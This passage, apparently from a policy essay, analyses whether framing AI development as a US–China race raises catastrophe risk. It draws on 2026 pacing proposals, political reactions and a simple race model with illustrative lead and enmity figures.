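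A common rule would solve this problem, but companies can't easily make one themselves. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. A single national project would pool the companies' leads, but it would concentrate power. The argument for a lead therefore depends on whether the American government is willing to slow its own companies, and race framing makes that harder to propose.

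### What happened when companies asked to slow down

Events in 2026 tested the second step. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the American government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that company heads and chief scientists were among the first signatories. The letter later had 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as the programmer Simon Willison notes.

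The letter asked for the ability to slow down later, which is easier to support than slowing down now. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, saying that the world would need to pace AI if progress became fast enough "at some point in the future" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

Amodei asked for more in his essay of 12 September, proposing that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to show how dangerous AI might behave. Current models do show this, so researchers could learn a great deal from them. He thinks an extra year or two to study them before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce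 the risk.

Rivals who stood to lose from Dario Amodei's advice largely agreed with it. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Altman said he would accept similar outside evaluators (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated support (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, dismissed the risks as overblown.

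Trump's reply that the country was ahead and should stay there is the most important evidence on this step, because in it he accepts the first step. He conceded that "we could put guardrails", but blamed "very negative forces" for raising fears about things that would not happen. Two days after the essay, he called Huang during a conference and told the audience that the danger was a hoax. Garekar also quotes his view that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", and found no firm plan for regulation among congressional leaders.

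The defenders argue that a country can give up some of its lead in an emergency, but Trump treated the lead as the goal. Race framing encourages that mistake because it makes a leading country that slows down seem to be giving up its chance to win.

Trump's later decisions were only slightly more cautious. Basu sums up the White House Accord of 29 September as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and let companies police themselves. The Straits Times reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. He rejected calls to work with China on AI safety only days after he and Xi agreed to open a channel for AI incidents, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

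Defenders can fairly answer that this is one president over a few months, that another might act differently, especially after a worse accident, and that a lead of several months is too small to test their claim. President Truman's decision to build the hydrogen bomb gives them some support. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists under Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought America's existing atomic bombs could deter the Soviet Union from using one. Truman approved the work in January 1950, after his advisers told him that the Soviet Union could build the weapon too. He might have chosen restraint if the Soviet Union had seemed ten years behind, but the United States had spent its four years as the only nuclear power building more bombs.

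### How many months anyone has spent

Anthropic has begun to give up some of its lead. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the morning of the announcement, so investors did not seem to expect a short delay to hurt the company much.

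Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much time these measures would gain. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and the first two rows are for a wait that applies throughout the period when AI is automating AI research.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
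| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |
| One six-week delay in training | 2 to 3 days for dangerous abilities in general | – |

The last measure gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers even the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI starts to improve itself. Even if every day of waiting delayed the next generation by a full day, 14 days for each would add up to only 12 weeks.

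A national lead of about seven months would cover any of these delays. The amount of caution so far has therefore depended less on how far behind China is than on how much delay each company can accept on its own and on the absence of a law. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei answers the objection about China similarly. Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

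But a seven-month lead would be too short if Amodei is right that safety needs one or two extra years. If Lifland is right that it needs many years, even the 24 months Anthropic hopes for would be too short. Slowing to half speed for a year would still use up six months of the lead if the rival continued at full speed. Two things could make the lead last longer. Chinese companies that rely on distillation would have less to copy if American companies released fewer new models, and fewer ideas would reach China as the gap closed, as in Gan's model of a pause between two countries.

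Whether a modest lead is worth pursuing depends on how likely the leader is to use it for safety work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% and that each extra year of safety work halves it. Six months of work would lower the risk to 14%. If there is only an even chance that the leader will do that work, the expected risk is 17%, which is a small improvement. If the haste and hostility needed to win the lead had first raised the risk above about 23%, pursuing the lead would have increased the risk overall.

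Each month of its lead that the country gives up for safety also reduces the advantage it would need for the third step.

### Whether the leader could set terms

A lead large enough to force terms on China would also frighten it. Amodei writes that a country three years behind in powerful AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing the US Marines of the Second World War. Chinese leaders who believed this would have a strong reason to sabotage American projects before the gap became that wide. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants. He also asks why anyone should assume the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

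Katzke and Futerman's central argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is that if superintelligence would be as decisive as the case for racing assumes, the state that is behind can't wait to see how the leader uses its victory. They think both countries would do better to agree on controls, and that such an agreement is achievable.

Defenders can answer part of this objection. Nuclear deterrence makes an open attack on American data centres unlikely, though it does less to prevent covert sabotage. Aschenbrenner and Amodei would also try to calm a weaker rival by offering it a share of the benefits, but China would find it hard to enforce such a promise. An agreement works only if each side believes the other will keep it, so the United States might want a lead in case talks fail. Lifland and his colleagues accept this last point. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to reach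 a deal with China. If China seemed determined to race regardless, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

*Against Racing to AGI* (2025), by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that racing would increase the danger of catastrophe and leave too little time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, racing would bring fewer benefits than its supporters expect, and cooperation, perhaps backed by careful deterrence, would secure most of the same benefits at a much lower risk.

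Defenders could correctly reply that a smaller prize also makes a lead safer to hold, because a rival that doesn't expect to be dominated has less reason to attack. But this reply undermines the third step, since a leader that can't dominate its rivals can't dictate terms to them. The defenders' best option is a lead large enough to give the leader time but too small to threaten China's survival, with any terms left to negotiation.

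History gives little reason to hope for more. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, about twice as long as the longest lead Anthropic hopes for, yet it could not get the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan. Some people urged American leaders to threaten war to force an agreement, but they chose not to. Leaders today would have even less reason to make such a threat, because China already has nuclear weapons.

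Members of Amodei's coalition would have to give up AI-powered repression, a condition that China's leaders would probably see as a threat to their hold on power. There are good reasons to oppose such repression, but a government that would accept inspections to avoid losing control of AI might refuse an offer that also required political reform. A separate agreement on safety would have a better chance of being accepted.

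In ChinAI, Ding argues that stricter chip controls will undermine the cooperation on safety that Anthropic says it wants, especially if inspectors come to rely on features built into the chips. A China that makes all its own chips could leave those features out. The controls have not prevented modest agreements so far, such as the one in Shenzhen. Anthropic argues that a large lead gives the United States more influence over safety in China, which fits Bessent's account of why Beijing agreed to talk. But Ding's objection is strongest for an agreement to slow development, which would require much more of China.

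If the leader can't set terms, a follower may still build a dangerous system once the leader's spare months run out. Amodei suggests two partial remedies in his second essay. Companies can publish safety techniques for others to adopt, and carefully built AI can help defend against others' carelessly built AI. He applies these ideas mainly to competing companies, but Chinese laboratories could use published techniques too. If they did, the leader's spare months would be more useful, because a follower might need only weeks to copy a method that took American researchers a year to find. Followers would be less likely to adopt a technique that slowed them down, though.

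### Holding a lead without talking of a race

A country can widen its lead by going faster or by slowing its rival. Going faster uses up the time the lead was supposed to provide. Most of Anthropic's proposals aim to slow China instead, by enforcing chip controls and preventing distillation, which doesn't require American companies to cut their testing. However, China may see the controls as an attempt to hold it back.

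Neither method requires officials to describe AI as a race. Anthropic warns that the word "race" falsely implies a finish line, although in its paper it also talks about "winning" and says that democracies must lead. Arbel and Tokson reject the race frame but still think a lead is worth having. In the 2013 formula, race language works against the purpose of a lead. If it helped to double the lead but also doubled enmity, the leader would take no more care than before.

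Both parties have supported the chip controls largely because they fear losing to China, and defenders of race framing might argue that Congress would never pay for chip enforcement or better security without that fear. But lawmakers could support limiting China's access to military technology without believing that whoever wins AI wins everything.

An official who wants a lead for safety's sake could also commit to giving up some of it to make AI safer. A law might require the leading American companies to slow down together whenever their models failed a test of control, as long as the government judged that the country was at least six months ahead. The government would need to publish its method for measuring the lead and decide in advance how much of it to give up. Companies could still rush when the race was closest, but the law would prevent a president from citing the country's lead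 as a reason to go faster.

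## Combining the effects into one estimate

Race framing may do harm by raising enmity, but it may also help by enlarging the leader's lead or improving its security. An official judging the frame as a whole has to combine these effects, and the 2013 race model offers a simple way to do that. The inputs below are illustrative, so the results show only how the effects combine.

### The break-even rule

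When both countries know who is ahead, the leader's safety in the model by Armstrong and colleagues is the lead divided by enmity. The risk of disaster is therefore

risk = 1 − Δ/e.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 40%. If race framing raises enmity to 0.75, the risk becomes 60%. If it also raises the lead to 0.45, the risk returns to 40%.

The effects cancel out because the lead and enmity both grew by half. Suppose instead that race framing multiplies the lead, Δ, by b and enmity, e, by a. The risk becomes 1 − bΔ/(ae), so in this model the framing is harmless only if it increases the lead by at least the same proportion as enmity (b ≥ a). The exception is a leader whose lead exceeds enmity, because it can already choose complete safety. With a lead of 0.3, for example, enmity could rise from 0.2 to 0.3 without increasing the risk.

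The rule is easier to apply in months. A team in the model gains one unit of speed by dropping every precaution, so a lead of 0.3 equals 30% of the delay that complete safety would cause. If that delay were two years, the lead would be about seven months, which was the average American lead in Epoch AI's January estimate. A frame that raised enmity by half would then have to add about three and a half months to the lead.

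Both effects have to go into the formula together, because a longer lead reduces the risk less when enmity is high. In the example, raising enmity alone adds 20 percentage points to the risk, and raising the lead alone subtracts 30. Adding these separate effects would give a risk of 30% under the frame, but the correct figure is 40%.

The formula covers only an accident with the winner's AI. If other catastrophes are independent, an analyst can include them by multiplying the chances of avoiding each one. Suppose the frame raises the risk of war from 2% to 5% but also improves security, which cuts the risk of a catastrophe after a theft from 5% to 2%. These changes cancel out, and the total risk is 44% with or without the frame. Without the better security, the lead would have to reach 0.46 instead of 0.45 to break even.

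### Choosing a figure for enmity

The model of a moratorium by Roussel and colleagues splits enmity into two judgements that are easier to make. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (second place is as good as first) to 1 (the winner takes all). C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the benefit of winning safely. In the terms of the 2013 model,

e = W/(1 + C).

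If the winner takes all and C is 1, enmity is 0.5. W can't go any higher, so the frame could raise enmity further only by making a catastrophe seem less bad relative to the prize. An enmity of 1 would require C to be 0, which means defeat is as bad as catastrophe. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes this assumption in its model but calls it probably unrealistic.

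The estimate also depends on whose enmity goes into the formula. The 2013 model assigns every team the same figure, but the runner-up's willingness to take risks limits how cautious the leader can be. While the United States is ahead, the relevant figure is China's enmity, and American officials have to act on their estimate of it. Race framing can therefore do harm by alarming China or by persuading American officials that China is more hostile than it is. With a lead of 0.3, a leader that estimates its rival's enmity at 0.75 when it is 0.5 runs a 60% risk, although it could have stayed ahead with a 40% risk.

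Underestimating a rival also raises the risk. If China's enmity is 0.75 and the United States assumes 0.5, the United States takes more care than its lead allows. China then overtakes it by cutting precautions, and the risk is 70%. An accurate warning about China's hostility would lower that to 60%. This is the model's strongest case for alarming language, and it depends on the alarm being justified.

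### Changing the assumptions

If nobody knows who is ahead, the risk is 1 − μ/(ne), which doesn't depend on the lead, so a bigger lead can't offset a rise in enmity. With μ at 0.8 and two teams, any rise in enmity above 0.4 adds to the risk, and a rise from 0.5 to 0.75 takes it from 20% to 47%. An analyst who can't decide between the two versions could average them. If each version is equally likely to be right and the frame raises the lead to 0.45, the expected risk rises from 30% to 43%.

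The break-even rule also assumes that the leader takes as much care as its lead allows. Fudenberg and Koh describe a leader that uses its lead this way. It races to a chosen distance above the safety threshold, then pauses until safety research or its rival catches up. Trump seemed to have a different approach in mind in September 2026, when he said that winning would itself help to address the risks, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026).

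Suppose race framing persuades the leader to take only half the care its lead allows. With a lead of 0.45 and an enmity of 0.75, its safety falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the risk rises from 40% to 70%. The lead would have to reach 0.9 to bring the risk back to 40%. But if the leader would have taken only half that care even without the frame, the risk is 70% either way and the original rule still holds.

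Security bodies could instead lower the risk by directly increasing safety work. The Trump administration's focus on the race has narrowed the work of AI safety institutes to cybersecurity and alignment, where a failure could damage national security, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. That could help prevent loss of control, though it neglects problems such as bias and privacy. Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, June 2026) also tells national security agencies to prioritize research on making AI reliable, steerable and controllable, and it promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage".

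How much such work helps depends on whether it slows development. Suppose researchers find precautions worth 0.3 that slow neither country down. The leader can then use its whole lead of 0.45 to add more precautions without letting its rival pass. Its safety rises to 0.75, and the risk falls from 40% to 25%. Suppose instead that the American government makes its own companies reach 0.75 by slowing down. At an enmity of 0.75, China would find it worthwhile to overtake them with a safety of just under 0.3, and the risk would be 70%. If both countries had to meet a minimum safety of 0.3, the risk would fall back to 25%, even if the precautions slowed them down.

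### Common mistakes

Critics of race framing can easily blame it for risk that comes from the rivalry itself. If two friendly countries had an enmity of 0.3, a lead of 0.3 would allow complete safety. With the same lead, rivalry might raise enmity to 0.5, for a risk of 40%, and race framing might raise it further to 0.75, for a risk of 60%. The framing would then account for only the last 20 percentage points. Critics make this mistake when they cite hostility that is older than the race framing, or that concerns a dispute, such as Taiwan, that would exist without it. Defenders make the same mistake when they credit the framing with the whole American lead. In the example, they could credit it with at most the increase in the lead from 0.3 to 0.45, and only if the framing caused that increase.

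Counting one effect twice is harder to spot. An analyst might raise enmity to 0.75, get a risk of 60%, and then add 20 percentage points because laboratories are testing less. But the 60% already includes the reduced testing, since that is how enmity raises the risk. In the other direction, an analyst might credit chip controls once for enlarging the lead and again for slowing China down, which are the same effect. Writing each effect next to the input it changes usually exposes the problem, because the duplicate has no separate input to change.

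The White House memorandum distinguishes security from safety, which some analysts treat as the same thing. It defines "AI security" as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, and "controllability" as the ability to monitor and correct a system. Locks, vetted staff and guarded weights do not on their own show that a model is safe. They belong in the estimate as protection against theft or as a way to keep the lead. Security and safety can also conflict. The memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or materially change an AI system the armed forces rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier that withdraws its product in wartime, but it could also delay a developer trying to fix a dangerous fault.

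The last mistake is to compare race framing with a world without competition. An estimate has this flaw if it assumes that the alternative carries no risk or that its developers have no rivals. Commercial competition would remain even if politicians changed how they talked about AI. Defenders of race framing make a similar mistake when they treat America stopping alone as the only alternative to racing. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which objected that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". That may well be true, but it is not an argument against describing the same policy in different words.

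### Rewording a strategy

The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) compares AI to the space race and says "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". A version without the race framing might read: "The United States and its allies must be able to defend themselves against hostile uses of AI, and must protect their own systems from theft and misuse." The administration would have little reason to object to this content, since the same introduction calls for preventing the misuse and theft of American technology and for monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI".

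Softer wording is not enough to reduce enmity if the text still describes a contest. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the White House's front page for the government's AI website, repeats the plan's opening almost word for word, but refers to "security benefits" for the country with the largest AI ecosystem where the plan refers to "military benefits". It still describes a race for global dominance, so there is little reason to expect a different effect on enmity.

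Brundage and Werner (2025) give a fuller example of the alternative in *America First Meets Safety First*. They keep the goal of American leadership and expect vigorous competition to continue, but they drop the idea that one country's gain must be the other's loss. They argue that China will eventually build very powerful AI, because it has the engineers and export controls can only delay its access to computing power. They conclude that the United States has an interest in how carefully China builds it.

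Brundage and Werner want American leaders to reassure Beijing that they don't mean to undermine the Communist Party's authority. If American leadership in AI looks like a threat to the Party's rule, Beijing might cut corners on safety, merge its AI companies into a national champion or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. They also want the United States to back up its reassurances with action, such as paying to fix security flaws in open-source software that everyone uses. They draw a lesson from the space race, in which the United States competed hard after Sputnik but also built institutions that other countries could join and worked to prevent collisions and debris in orbit. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, has since proposed another modest approach, "AI safety in parallel".

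Suppose the original sentence produces an enmity of 0.75 and a lead of 0.45, as before. Suppose the reworded sentence produces an enmity of 0.6, since the rivalry and some of the fear remain. The reworded sentence might also win less support for chip controls and security spending, so the table shows two possible leads for it.

| Wording | Enmity | Lead | Risk if both know who is ahead | Risk if nobody knows |
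|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.75 | 0.45 | 40% | 47% |
| Reworded, with all of the extra lead | 0.6 | 0.45 | 25% | 33% |
| Reworded, with none of the extra lead | 0.6 | 0.3 | 50% | 33% |

If both countries know who is ahead, the reworded sentence breaks even at a lead of 0.36, so it has to preserve two fifths of the lead that the race language added. That seems achievable if lawmakers support chip controls mainly because of China's armed forces, and less so if they need the appeal of a race to fund enforcement. Brundage and Werner's argument about export controls also suggests that the extra lead would shrink over time, while the hostility created in gaining it might last.

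The enmity of 0.6 is the least certain number in the table. Chinese officials may pay little attention to a reassuring sentence while new chip controls arrive, and Brundage and Werner do not measure how much wording matters. They suggested in April 2025 that Trump's liking for deals could lead to cooperation with China on AI safety. The agreements of 2026 partly support that suggestion, though Trump reached them while still using the language of winning. A researcher could replace the invented figures with results from a survey experiment that measured officials' enmity after they had read one version or the other. Chinese readers would be the most useful group to survey while the United States is ahead.

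Rewording does less for a document whose orders already favour speed. In the Department of War's January 2026 strategy, Hegseth wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". An editor could change this to "Adversaries are adopting military AI, so our forces need reliable systems in time to defend against them." But Hegseth's statement that slowness is riskier than "imperfect alignment" doesn't mention a race, so the edit would leave it in place, along with the board that waives requirements. An editor who also deleted that statement would change the policy as well as the frame, and any fall in risk could come from either. An official who wants more testing should make both changes, but shouldn't attribute the whole improvement to the new wording.
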